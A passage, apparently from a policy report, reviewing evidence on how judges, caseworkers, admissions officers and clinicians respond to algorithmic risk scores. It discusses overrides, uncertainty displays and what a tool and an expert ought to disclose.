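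Defendants who score just above and just below a cut-off are nearly alike, so a difference in their sentences probably comes from the recommendation. In the 2019 version of the paper, Stevenson and Doleac report that defendants just below the cut-off were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those just above it, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter. Judges therefore took the recommendation into account, although they diverted fewer than half of the people the guidelines recommended for diversion.

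Stevenson and Doleac estimated the overall effect by comparing defendants who were eligible for a score with those who were not, before and after the tool was introduced. Their online appendix (2023) gives results for about 64,600 defendants. The share of eligible defendants who went to jail or prison rose by 1.0 percentage point relative to ineligible defendants (95 per cent range −0.7 to +2.7). The share with a new felony conviction within three years rose by 0.8 points from a base of 19 per cent (range −0.2 to +1.8). Judges had shifted prison terms from low-scoring to high-scoring defendants, but there was no sign that reoffending fell.

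One possible reason is that the score contained little information, so a judge who set it aside lost little information. Its AUC was 0.579, near the bottom of the 0.57 to 0.75 range that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give for the larger studies of sentencing tools. Stevenson and Doleac built their own model with many more inputs, including race, and its AUC was only 0.591. They point out that the tool covers people convicted of similar, low-level offences, who are hard to rank.

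Age is another reason. Young people reoffend more often, so the tool gave them higher scores, but judges were reluctant to lock them up. Stevenson and Doleac estimated how the tool changed the treatment of young defendants compared with older ones, and how much it would have changed if judges had followed every recommendation:

| Change for young defendants relative to older ones | What judges did | Full compliance |
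|---|---|---|
| Chance of jail or prison | +4 points | +15 points |
| Length of sentence | +12% | +53% |

The figures give little evidence that the score overstated young people's risk and that the judges were correcting it. Among defendants with the same score and the same recommended sentence, young people received sentences about 24 per cent shorter. The gap was still about 23 per cent after the researchers also allowed for the judge and for their own, slightly better, risk forecast. The 2024 paper calls the judges' departures "suggestive of alternative objectives". The cautious wording is reasonable, because some judges may have known facts about particular defendants that made them less risky than their records suggested.

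In one of the simulations, judges comply fully by sparing every low-risk defendant jail and prison, and the share of eligible defendants locked up falls by about 19 percentage points. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) quotes Stevenson and Doleac's finding that strict adherence would also have brought "a small increase in recidivism" and relatively longer sentences for the young. A more accurate score would not settle whether the judges should have complied, because that depends on how Virginia weighs these results.

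### A recommendation added to an unchanged score

Agencies usually introduce a score and a recommendation together, so nobody can tell which of them changes decisions. Kentucky introduced them separately. Its bail judges already had access to a risk level based on a score from 0 to 24. The levels were low (0–5), moderate (6–13) and high (14–24), according to the Minneapolis Fed. In June 2011, a new policy kept the same score but recommended that judges set no money bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants.

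Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used bail decisions from 2011 to 2013 to compare low-risk and moderate-risk defendants with high-risk ones, for whom the recommendation did not change. Decisions without money bail became about 50 per cent more common for low-risk and moderate-risk cases, and about 40 per cent more common for cases just below the line between moderate and high risk.

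The new policy also required judges to consider the score, which some had not been doing. Albright looked at how sharply decisions changed at the line between low and moderate risk, where the recommendation stayed the same, and estimated that judges had already been using the risk level in about 80 per cent of cases. After allowing for the cases in which they had not, she attributed an increase of 30 to 40 per cent among the borderline cases to the recommendation alone.

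Albright argues that a recommendation changes judges' decisions because it reduces the blame they bear for a mistake. When a judge releases someone as recommended and he is arrested again, part of the responsibility falls on whoever designed the policy. The judges had already seen the scores, so adding a recommendation should have changed nothing if it affected only what they believed about risk. Decisions without money bail also rose by about 15 percentage points for people who faced minor charges and had none of the tool's risk factors, and whose low risk was obvious without a score.

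This is better evidence for the defensibility explanation than the online experiments, because the judges had reputations to protect. It is still indirect, because a judge might also accept a recommendation to save time, since bail decisions take only minutes, or because she regards state policy as an instruction. Elections provide a more specific test. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that just before an election, judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain high-risk defendants, and that their release decisions returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct by released defendants hardly changed. A score does not become more accurate as an election approaches, so these judges probably followed it for some reason other than its accuracy.

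A low score may also protect a lenient judge from blame. Virginia used a separate tool for sex offenders, which allowed longer sentences for those with high scores but no reduction for the others. Even so, fewer sex offenders went to prison after the state introduced it, and their sentences became shorter on average. Judges told Stevenson and Doleac that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for a judge than detaining someone who would not have. The researchers hypothesize that low scores protected judges who gave lighter sentences.

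This protection from blame is dangerous when the score contains a hidden error, because a wrong recommendation protects the judge just as well as a right one. Albright cites a 2012 study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl, which found that when arithmetic mistakes made the recommendations from sentencing guidelines too high or too low, they affected the sentences judges gave. Those guidelines were simpler than a modern risk tool, and someone could have found the mistakes by adding up the points again.

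Kentucky's policy had less effect than the rise in lenient bail suggests. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) concludes that the reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration rates, and that judges varied tremendously in how closely they followed the tools. More lenient bail does not necessarily reduce incarceration, since some defendants can pay the money a judge sets.

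### Whether judges' overrides improve predictions

More than 40 American counties use the Public Safety Assessment, a nine-factor bail tool whose developers derived its points from about 750,000 past cases. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomised trial in which judges received the assessment in some cases but not in others. The trial examined how the assessment affected their decisions in relation to missed court dates, new offences and new violent offences.

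In the preliminary data, seeing the assessment made little overall difference to the judges' decisions. It may have made them more lenient to women at every level of risk and stricter with men whom the tool rated as risky, but the team calls this evidence only suggestive. The team also calculated which decisions would best balance the harm of misconduct against the harm of needless detention. The tool's recommendations looked too severe unless a county considers misconduct very harmful. A judge who was more lenient than the tool could therefore have made the right decision even if she accepted its estimate of risk.

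A trial that only shows or withholds a score is a poor test of whether judges notice its errors. The average effect would be small if judges ignored the score, or if they followed it towards harsher decisions in some cases and milder ones in others. To tell which happened, researchers need to know which scores were wrong, or at least what happened after judges overrode the score.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, used records from a large American city to study how judges respond to algorithmic recommendations on pretrial release. The records begin in October 2016, according to *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, a digest from the National Bureau of Economic Research. Release rates fell sharply at the score where the recommendation changed from release to detention, so the judges were using the tool. But they often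 overrode it, for defendants with low scores as well as high ones.

A fair comparison has to hold the number of releases constant, because a judge who releases more people will see more misconduct. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 20 of them miss court or are arrested again. If the tool had released the 80 with the lowest scores and 17 of them had done the same, the judge's overrides would have added three cases of misconduct. The figure of 17 is partly an estimate, because the tool's 80 would include some people whom the judge detained, and nobody observed how they would have behaved on release (the selective labels problem).

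Angelova and colleagues found that 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of the judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10 per cent of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. They seem to have made more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked and to have overreacted less to very noticeable events, though the team calls this evidence suggestive.

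The benchmark assumes that a bail judge is trying to prevent misconduct. If she releases a man because his children have nobody else to look after them, and he then misses court, the comparison counts her decision as a bad forecast. This objection would be much stronger for sentencing, where judges also consider blame and punishment. Bail has a narrower legal purpose, mainly to ensure that defendants return to court and that the public is safe, so other goals cannot easily explain the poor results for most judges.

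The average would still mislead a court that wanted one rule for all judges. Banning overrides would prevent many bad decisions by the 90 per cent, but also some good ones by the other 10. Giving every judge the same freedom to override would keep those good decisions along with the bad ones. To set different rules for different judges, the court would need a long record for each, because a handful of good overrides could easily be luck.

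### Tools that professionals barely used

In some courts, whether overrides are wise hardly matters because few judges consult the tool. Pennsylvania introduced a sentencing tool in July 2020, ten years after its legislature ordered one. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 23 people about it, including 15 judges from five counties. Only two judges said they consulted it regularly, and neither could remember it affecting a decision.

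The tool gives each offender a score from 0 to 18. Being under 21 adds five points, for example, and being over 49 adds none. But judges don't see the score. A box on the sentencing form contains "Additional Information" if the offender is in the low-risk or high-risk category, and "NA" otherwise. "Additional Information" is a suggestion that the judge order a report on the offender's background before sentencing. Since the label is the same for both categories, the judge cannot tell from it whether the tool rates the offender as low-risk or high-risk.

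An earlier design showed the score and how it compared with other people's. The state's sentencing commission removed these features after critics argued that the tool would reinforce racial bias. It also dropped the part of the tool that predicted violent crime, which an outside audit had found raised too many false alarms. Public debate led the commission to remove at least one known source of error before any judge used the tool, but also most of the information a judge might have wanted.

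Judges gave Pruss several reasons for ignoring the label. Most had settled habits about when to order a report and didn't want to change them. Many did not know where the label appeared, and one, who did not believe the county had such a tool, phoned a supervising judge during the interview. Ordering a report can take 60 days or more, which may mean a longer wait in jail for someone facing a minor sentence. About half the judges also worried that a formula ignores a defendant's humanity, but Pruss found that distrust of algorithms was usually a secondary reason. Some of the judges who ignored this tool were enthusiastic about other tools.

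Pruss approached 86 judges to get her 15 interviews, and those who agreed probably knew more about risk tools than most. This strengthens her finding, because less interested judges are unlikely to use the tool more than those she interviewed. The commission's own figures also show that judges ordered background reports about as often after the tool was introduced as before. She says the result supports abandoning risk tools, which use public money without demonstrated benefits. Her argument is persuasive for this tool but weaker for tools that show judges a score, since Virginia's judges did respond to one.

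Public defenders, who represent clients unable to afford a lawyer, were just as unresponsive to software that predicted the sentence a client was likely to receive. The prediction could help them judge whether a plea offer was good. *Barriers to Adopting Predictive Algorithms* (Abrams, Collopy and colleagues, 2026) reports that the defenders expressed strong interest before the researchers gave them the software, but used it so little that the researchers could not measure its effect on sentences.

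The software predicted sentences more accurately than the defenders did, yet some defenders distrusted it because it lacked facts that they had. Meehl's clinicians also had facts that the formulas lacked, and their forecasts were still less accurate. The defenders were right that their extra facts might be useful, but they could have started from the software's forecast and adjusted it for those facts. Inexperience probably doesn't explain why their forecasts were less accurate, because defenders learn the sentence in case after case and so get much better feedback than hotline workers do.

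Abrams and colleagues also found that lawyers need a clear benefit before they will change how they work, and that ethical questions about the design reduced trust. *Would You Be A Tool To Validate A Tool?* (2016), a post on the criminal defence blog Simple Justice, reproduces an invitation that appears to describe the same project. The invitation offered software that would estimate "the range of potential case outcomes" for a client. If the final version kept that feature, the lawyers neglected the tool even though it disclosed some of its uncertainty.

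### Two scores for the same college applicant

None of these studies changed a score while keeping everything else about the case the same. Doing that would usually be unethical, because researchers would have to give some people a score they knew to be worse. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, avoided this problem by using predictive multiplicity, which means that equally accurate models can give the same person different scores. They built two models of about equal accuracy and chose at random which model's score appeared in each applicant's file.

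The experiment covered 19,545 applications to a highly selective American university in the 2022 admissions round. Both models estimated an applicant's chance of admission from school records, essays, activities and background, but not standardized test scores. One was trained on one earlier year of applications and the other on two. On later applicants, their AUCs were 0.81 and 0.82. Officers saw a score from 1 to 10, where 10 meant the most likely to be admitted, and did not know which model had produced it.

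The models put 73.2 per cent of applicants in different score bands, and the average difference across all applicants was about one and a half bands. Differences were most common in the middle of the scale. An officer who saw a 6 could not tell that an equally good model might have given the same applicant a 4 or an 8.

Lee and colleagues then compared admission rates among the 14,305 applicants whose two scores differed:

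| Which model's score was higher | Applicants | Admitted when officers saw the higher score | Admitted when officers saw the lower score | Difference in points (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 7,166 | 4.48% | 4.20% | +0.29 (0.48) |
| Model 2 | 7,139 | 4.27% | 3.71% | +0.56 (0.46) |
| Either | 14,305 | 4.38% | 3.96% | +0.42 (0.33) |

The team concludes that the officers' decisions were "largely invariant" to which score they saw, but the experiment does not exclude an effect that an applicant would care about. The 95 per cent range for the difference is 0.42 ± 1.96 × 0.33, or about −0.2 to +1.1 percentage points. This excludes a large effect in absolute terms, but the university admitted only about 4 per cent of these applicants, so a rise of 1.1 points would increase an applicant's chance by more than a quarter. Even the central estimate would increase it by about a tenth.

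If officers were following the score, a bigger disagreement should have had a bigger effect. Lee and colleagues looked for this pattern and did not find it, but their breakdown seems to contain a slip. When Model 1's score was three bands higher than Model 2's, the university admitted 5.3 per cent of applicants whose files carried the higher score and 1.6 per cent of those whose files carried the lower one. The paper lists this as a negative effect, although by its own definition it is positive. The same reversal affects every other gap size at which Model 1 gave the higher score. The corrected results, with both directions combined, are:

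| Gap between the two scores | Applicants | Admitted with the higher score | Admitted with the lower score | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 band | 6,375 | 4.6% | 5.1% | −0.5 |
| 2 bands | 3,880 | 4.9% | 3.7% | +1.2 |
| 3 bands | 2,213 | 4.0% | 1.6% | +2.4 |
| 4 bands | 1,156 | 3.7% | 3.3% | +0.4 |
| 5 or 6 bands | 626 | 0.9% | 3.8% | −2.9 |

The differences still do not grow steadily with the gap, so the team's conclusion holds. The result for a gap of three bands would be unlikely to arise by chance, even as one of five rows. But officers who were swayed by a gap of three bands should also have been swayed by a gap of five or six, where the difference is in the opposite direction.

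The team also checked the 3,561 applicants whom at least one model had placed in the top two bands, since a score might matter more for people with a real prospect of admission. The university admitted about 9 per cent of this group. The team reports an average effect of −0.5 points, which becomes about +0.5 with the same correction, with a range from −1.4 to +2.4. This range is too wide to show whether strong applicants gained from a better score.

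Lee and colleagues acknowledge that even a true effect of zero would have two possible explanations. Officers may have given the score almost no weight, or they may have used it but treated a difference of a band or two as unimportant. The team infers that the scores mattered because admission rates rose with them. But strong applicants tend to have both high scores and strong files, so the same pattern would appear if officers had read only the files.

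The university had also made the score easy to disregard. It described the number as a rough guide to which files deserved early attention, set no cut-offs, and let experienced staff decide after reading essays and references. A score with a default action might have had more influence, as Kentucky's recommendation did. The experiment did not vary any of these conditions, so it cannot show which mattered.

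### Why resistance is not proof of good judgement

An admissions officer whose decisions are unaffected by an arbitrary difference between two models' scores is protected from one kind of hidden error. But she may simply never have looked at the score, in which case she also missed any useful information it contained. We can't tell which happened by checking whether her decisions were correct, because admissions has no agreed right answer. Both models predicted earlier officers' decisions, so neither score was the correct one.

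Virginia's judges used their freedom to depart from the risk score to spare young defendants, an aim that many people accept. They also gave black defendants sentences about 15 per cent longer than other defendants with the same score and the same recommended sentence, which few people would defend. The difference was about 13 per cent after Stevenson and Doleac allowed for the judge and for their own risk prediction. In slides on the Kentucky study, Albright reports that judges departed from lenient recommendations more often for black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk. Some of those judges may have had relevant information about individuals, but nothing in the results suggests that they were catching errors in the score.

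A judge's confidence is no better as a sign of skill. Seven of the 15 judges Pruss interviewed considered their own sentencing better than other judges'. Nine said judges don't like being told what to do, but did not think this applied to them. Many thought a risk tool might help less experienced colleagues. Any of them could be right about themselves, but a judge in the weaker 90 per cent of Angelova and colleagues' sample could sincerely say the same.

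A court could test a judge's judgement by comparing how often she overrides correct scores and faulty ones. Suppose an audit finds 100 past cases in which the score was too high because a clerk had entered the wrong criminal record, and matches them with 100 similar cases in which the record was right. If the judge released people against the tool's advice in 30 cases of each kind, she was probably not noticing the errors. If she did so in 60 of the faulty cases and 15 of the correct ones, she almost certainly had information that exposed many of the errors. Allegheny's software fault allowed a rough version of this comparison for hotline workers, but none of the court studies described here made one.

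The audit would also have to set aside overrides that had nothing to do with risk. A judge who releases a 19-year-old because of his age might do so whether his record was right or wrong, which would make her look worse at noticing errors than she is. The court can identify such cases only if judges write down their own estimate of the risk next to the decision. If she wrote 30 per cent and the score was also 30 per cent, the court can tell that she accepted the forecast and released him for another reason.

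## What to require the tool and the expert to disclose

A court or agency can audit its overrides only if people record the right information before anyone knows the outcome. On the hotline, an auditor would find a score band and a three-word note, which is too little to judge either the tool or the worker. The county could require more detail from both, but each extra line takes time to read, and some disclosures change how people feel about a score without improving their decisions.

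### What the screen could show

The county could add information to the band or hide the score when its error is large. For the family in the running case, the options would look like this:

| Disclosure | What the supervisor would see | What would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Counts from past cases | "30 of 100 past families had a child placed in care within two years" | Missing records, and any change since those cases |
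| A range | "22 to 40 per cent" | The same |
| A flag for missing inputs | "Jail records from other counties not searched" | How far the missing fact would move the score |
| A flag for disagreement | "An equally accurate model gives 11 per cent" | Errors that all the models share |
| No score | "No score for this family" | Any useful information in the score |

The counts are probably the most useful one-line disclosure, because they show the supervisor that "risk" means placement and give her the numbers she needs to work out the range. Few tools offer even this much. *Forks Over Knives* (2020) reports that criminal-justice tools generally give no indication of the uncertainty in a risk level, and that there is little evidence that levels such as "medium" lead to better decisions. It also warns that finer detail, such as percentile ranks, may make judges less consistent with one another.

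Some statisticians prefer a prediction set, a list of outcomes that includes the true one in a chosen share of cases, such as 90 per cent. *Nested Conformal Prediction Sets for Classification with Applications to Probation Data* (2021) applies the method to people on probation. A list of one outcome is a fairly definite forecast, while a longer list shows that the tool cannot tell the listed outcomes apart. But a tool can meet the guarantee without ever listing a rare outcome, as it would if it listed only "not placed" for every child in Allegheny. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that such guarantees may matter less to decision-makers than other properties of the list, and advises against generalising from any single experiment.

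### Ranges, caveats and trust

Experiments on ordinary statistics suggest that showing a tool's error on screen would reduce staff trust less than an agency may fear, at least when the error appears as numbers. The first experiment in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) had 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, tigers or global temperature. Some who read about unemployment saw only an estimate of 1,484,000 people out of work in Britain. Others also saw a range of 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence saying that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. Across the three topics, average trust in the number was 4.52 with no mention of uncertainty, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the sentence.

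The team pooled four such experiments and found that a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, while a verbal caveat lowered it by 0.55. They then tested 1,531 readers of the BBC News website. A range made an unemployment rate seem slightly less certain to these readers but did not reduce their trust in it. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports similar results for Covid-19 statistics with 10,519 people.

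Van der Bles and colleagues (2020) found that halving or doubling the width of the range hardly changed how uncertain readers thought the number was. This could be a problem for an agency with few past cases, because a supervisor might react to "15 to 52 per cent", the range for a band of only 20 families, much as she would to "22 to 40 per cent". The team suggests that readers without context cannot tell a wide range from a narrow one. The county could add "the whole range is above the action threshold" as context, but the experiments did not test such a line.

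People also draw different conclusions about a source that gives a range. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes studies in which 25 to 49 per cent of participants took the range as a sign of honesty and competence, and 8 to 20 per cent took it as a sign of the opposite.

These experiments measured the public's trust in published facts, whereas the supervisor has to act on a forecast. Less trust is also the right response to a poor number. There is less evidence on decisions, and it is less encouraging. In a small experiment, *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) found that specialists were less confident in their decisions when they were shown a forecast's uncertainty. Adding the forecast's past performance did not significantly restore their confidence. Their confidence was not significantly related to how well they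 did the task, so the drop in confidence does not show that the display made their decisions better or worse.

Knowing a tool's track record may not be enough for people to use it well. Participants in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) learned that an AI system had been right about 76 per cent of the time. After seeing its answers, they were right only 49.8 per cent of the time, so they would probably have done much better by copying it. Explanations then raised their confidence but not their accuracy. A county that adds ranges or explanations to its screen should therefore test whether decisions improve, because a staff survey would not show this.

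### What Allegheny's hotline workers asked for

For *Why Do I Care What's Similar?* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues interviewed 12 call screeners and supervisors in Allegheny about ten possible changes to the tool, though not everyone had time to discuss all ten.

| Proposed change | Workers asked | Found it at least somewhat helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Let workers add or remove facts that the score uses | 8 | 8 |
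| List facts the tool used that the worker may have missed | 7 | 6 |
| List what the tool used beside what it could not use | 8 | 6 |
| Show what happened in similar past cases | 9 | 6 |
| Show workers how their own past cases turned out | 6 | 4 |

Most workers found a curve showing the range of possible scores unhelpful. Two said they would ignore it and use the score at its peak, and another expected it to confuse her. They preferred a warning that a case was unusual, with the reasons listed. One remembered a child with serious behavioural problems whose score was low because his treatment had been in another county. The county had to investigate despite the score. A flag for missing inputs would have shown the worker what was wrong and where to look, whereas a range would have shown only that the score might be wrong.

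They disagreed about the value of similar past cases. Some wanted to use the outcomes to support their recommendations, but one supervisor objected: "Why do I care what’s similar? It’s not this case." Her objection applies equally to the score. Others doubted that the county's records captured the similarities that mattered.

The most popular idea, letting workers remove facts from the calculation, is also risky. Workers wanted to remove a dead relative's history, or a father's jail term from ten years ago. Such changes could correct real faults, but a worker could also keep removing facts until the score matched her opinion. Several workers saw this danger and suggested that the supervisor should see both the original and the adjusted score, and that the worker should have to explain each change in writing. A county that allows adjustments should require both safeguards. It should also check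 the adjusted scores separately against outcomes, because the counts for a band describe families whose scores no one had adjusted.

These reactions to sketches came from staff in one county, and Kawakami and colleagues did not test whether any of the changes improved decisions. The interviews are therefore better evidence of which warnings workers would understand than of which would help.

### A flag when equally good models disagree

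A developer who has built several equally accurate models could warn the supervisor when the models disagree about a family. Such disagreement is common, and *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) reports it in medical models whose training differed only slightly.

The main difficulty is deciding when to show the flag. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) examined models whose accuracy was within about 1 per cent of the best model's on COMPAS data about violent reoffending. For 72.9 per cent of African-Americans and 37.2 per cent of white people, at least one of these models contradicted the best model's prediction. A judge who saw a flag on nearly three-quarters of black defendants' files would probably start to ignore it, or distrust scores for black defendants in general.

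The hotline could show fewer flags by reporting only disagreements that affect the decision. If one model puts a family at 30 per cent and another at 40, both figures are above the action threshold and the supervisor can ignore the difference. If the second model gives 11 per cent, she needs to know. The county could also average the models before showing a score. In the earlier invented example, the average of 30 and 11 per cent is close to the 20 per cent that a better model would have given.

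*Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) calls for research on how to explain such disagreements between models to decision-makers. In Lee and colleagues' admissions experiment, the officers saw one model's score and never learned that another model disagreed, so the experiment does not answer that question.

### Withholding a score or slowing the reader down

Hiding a score that is likely to be wrong, which seems the simplest remedy, works only if the professional then decides as she would have without a tool. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption with 259 clinicians in nine American states.

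Each clinician read nine real cases of patients in hospital with severe breathing difficulty, and chose treatments for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. A patient could have any combination of the three, or none. The first three cases came without AI. In the other six, the researchers randomly assigned clinicians either to see all of a tool's predictions or to see a message that the model "defers to you" in place of the wrong ones. They also withheld a few correct predictions, about 11 per cent of the total withheld, because no real system would detect errors perfectly. The results cover only the diagnoses where this procedure would withhold a prediction:

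| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Patients without the condition who were treated for it | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Patients with the condition who were not treated for it | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the predictions brought needless treatment back to its usual level, but missed treatment stayed about 11 points higher than without AI. Clinicians may have read the message as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, although all of them had ticked a box confirming that it was not. They may also have paid more attention to the conditions whose predictions they could still see. This result is worrying for a hotline, because withholding predictions reduced only needless treatment, the less serious mistake.

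The cases without AI always came first, so practice or tiredness could explain part of the difference from that baseline. The team also tested each AI group against the baseline rather than against the other group. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 2 among those who had, but those who had used one were also older and more often physicians. The experiment favoured withholding in one respect, since the researchers knew the correct diagnoses and could hide every wrong prediction, whereas a county does not know which of today's scores are wrong.

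A more selective rule shows the score only when it is likely to be better than the person's own first estimate. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) tested a trained policy of this kind with participants who estimated the risk posed by 50 defendants. The policy displayed the tool's estimate in 37 per cent of cases, and that estimate was better than the participant's in about two-thirds of them. The tool's estimate would still have been better in about a fifth of the cases where it was not shown. A person who knows the rule may also take the absence of advice as a sign that her first estimate was good.

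Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, compare withholding with "selective friction", in which the reader always sees the prediction but a yellow flag marks uncertain ones and is meant to make her stop and think. Friction can also be a delay or an extra step before the score appears. Readers still get whatever information the score contains, but they may ignore the flag or overreact to it. Jabbour and colleagues did not test a flag, so their results show a weakness of withholding but don't show that friction works better.

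The flag also has to measure the right thing. Sargeant and colleagues use entropy:

H = −p log₂(p) − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Here p is the predicted risk. Entropy is 0 when p is 0 or 100 per cent, and is highest, at 1, when p is 50 per cent. A risk of 5 per cent has an entropy of 0.29, a risk of 20 per cent has 0.72, and the family's risk of 30 per cent has 0.88. If the county flagged every score with an entropy above 0.8, it would flag risks between about 24 and 76 per cent.

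Entropy would be a poor measure of hidden error for the hotline. A 30 per cent risk has the same entropy whether it is based on 20 past families or 10,000. A family at 20 per cent, exactly on the action threshold, would get no flag, even though its decision is the closest. The county would do better to flag a score when an important input is missing or when the score's plausible range crosses the threshold.

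### Who bears the cost when uncertainty is unequal

Tools tend to be less certain about kinds of people who rarely appear in their data. In a hypothetical county, the records are too thin for a reliable score for 400 of every 1,000 newly arrived families, but for only 100 of every 1,000 settled ones. Suppose that a child will come to harm in 10 per cent of these unscored families in both groups, and that an investigation would prevent it. If the county hides the unreliable scores and supervisors assume that a family without a score is low-risk, they will miss 40 harmed children among the newcomers and 10 among the settled families. If they investigate every family without a score, they will needlessly investigate 360 newcomer families and 90 settled ones. Because the county's records have more gaps for newcomers, either policy leads to four times as many mistakes about them, which harm children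 under the first policy and mostly parents under the second.

Withholding uncertain scores could be unlawful in Britain. Under the Equality Act 2010, a rule that looks neutral but puts a protected group, such as an ethnic minority, at a particular disadvantage is lawful only if it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Sargeant and colleagues argue that withholding uncertain scores is hard to defend on this test because it sends some groups through a different and less consistent process. Flagging them is easier to defend because everyone's decision still uses the score. Public bodies must also consider how their practices affect equality.

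Sargeant and colleagues acknowledge that the legal argument for flags is stronger than the practical one. They worry most that a judge will see "low risk" with a yellow flag and give a harsh sentence anyway. If judges do this more often to minority defendants, the flag harms the people it was meant to protect. Sargeant and colleagues mistakenly describe Angelova and colleagues' study of overrides as being about lenders. It was about bail judges, so it supports their doubts about judges but is little evidence about credit decisions.

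An agency should publish how often it flags or withholds scores for each group, and what its staff then decide. If one group gets many more flags because the tool is badly calibrated for that group, the developer should fix the calibration first.

### What the expert should write down

The worker can make her opinion easier to check by recording it before she sees the score, stating a probability, naming a fact that the tool lacks, and letting the county log how her overrides turn out.

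Recording the expert's opinion before she sees the score keeps it independent and may also preserve honest doubt. In one experiment with 876 people, reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people who were automatically shown AI advice were much less willing to say that they did not know. Their share of correct answers was also lower, by about 20 percentage points in the ordinary condition and 13 when the stakes were higher. The size of that drop depends on how good the advice is, so it would not carry over to a good risk tool. The hotline's form should still ask for the expert's opinion before showing the score, and include "I don't know" as an option.

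A probability lets the supervisor compare the worker's opinion with the action threshold. Words are a poor substitute because people interpret them differently. *Forks Over Knives* cites a study in which federal judges in New York attached different probabilities to the same legal standards of proof. "No immediate concern" could similarly mean 2 per cent to one worker and 20 per cent to another. The worker's number may be wrong, but the county can correct a consistent error. If she said 5 per cent in 40 calls and 6 of the children later entered care, the county should read her 5 per cent as about 15 per cent.

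The form also has to name the event whose probability is being estimated. Kawakami and colleagues asked five Allegheny workers about this, and all five thought that the tool predicted a different kind of risk from the one they assessed. One explained that she thought about immediate safety rather than removal. The worker should therefore give one estimate for serious harm in the next week and another for placement within two years, because only the placement estimate is comparable with the score.

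When the supervisor has to decide today, a fact is the most useful thing the worker can disclose, because the supervisor can check it by telephone. The entry should say where the fact came from, who could confirm it and whether the tool already uses it. But an expert may recognise danger without being able to say how, as the neonatal nurses did. If the form requires a fact for every override, a worker with only an impression will probably make up a better-sounding reason. The form should therefore accept "impression only", and the county can later compare how those calls turned out with calls where the worker named a fact.

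The override log takes years to become informative. Suppose that 15 per cent of families have a child placed after a worker overrides a high score. By Wilson's formula, the county would need about 250 overrides before the top of the uncertainty range fell below the 20 per cent threshold. A worker with 40 overrides a year would take more than six years to reach that number. The county could get an answer sooner by pooling overrides that different workers made for the same reason, such as "another adult now looks after the child".

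Workers will resist the log if managers use it to punish them. Allegheny's staff already felt pressure not to disagree with the score too often, and two of the six whom Kawakami and colleagues asked about feedback did not want it, fearing it would be used for surveillance. One supervisor proposed counting only outcomes within 90 days, because a later placement may follow something nobody could have foreseen, such as a mother's death. That would be fairer to workers, but the county also needs two-year outcomes to compare workers with the tool. It could use 90-day outcomes for individual feedback and two-year outcomes for anonymous totals.

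### Structured forms and reasons written afterwards

Structured professional judgement requires the expert to give much more than a number and a fact. The best-known example, the HCR-20, has ten items on a patient's history, five on his present condition and five on how staff will manage the risk. Silva (2020), in *The HCR-20 and violence risk assessment*, reports that NHS England requires an HCR-20 for every patient in secure forensic services, even those who have never been violent, and an update every six months. Silva, a psychiatrist, says that his psychologist colleagues spend dozens of hours reading notes to complete it, and that the results are too long to read.

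Such forms predict violence about as well as computed scores, according to the research described earlier, but better forecasts would not necessarily prevent violence. Silva writes that only one randomised trial had tested whether a structured form reduces violence, and that its result was negative. In that trial, published in 2013, Troquete and others used a form called START with forensic outpatients. They combined the form with shared care planning, so the trial does not isolate the form's effect. It also does not show that START's forecasts were wrong, since staff may have identified the right patients but had no effective treatment to offer. The trial is still a good reason not to impose a long form on the assumption that it makes anyone safer.

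Silva also cites research in which most items on such forms did not predict violence, and a study in which random combinations of risk factors did as well as the standard lists. Both findings are reasons to use a short form, although his article is openly polemical and gives few figures, and an item that predicts little may still help staff plan treatment.

His most damaging observation is that staff often update the form after they have made the decision it is supposed to inform. A complete form protects them whether or not it influenced the decision, because an inquiry into a patient's violent act may blame a missing or outdated one. A reader cannot tell from the finished form whether it was updated before or after the decision.

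A computer can prevent the simplest version of this by timestamping each entry and marking later additions. It cannot stop a worker from deciding in the first minute of a call and then looking for reasons. The county can detect this by checking whether her reasons distinguish the calls she closes from the ones she sends for investigation. If she cites a grandparent at home in 20 closed calls, but a grandparent was at home just as often in the calls she wanted investigated, that probably wasn't why she closed them.

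### What courts and statutes require

None of the leading rulings requires a court or agency to show the margin of error of an individual's score. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS at sentencing if the score did not determine the sentence. As Sargeant and colleagues describe, it required five written warnings with every report. The warnings state that:

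- the company treats the calculation as a trade secret
- the score describes groups rather than a particular person
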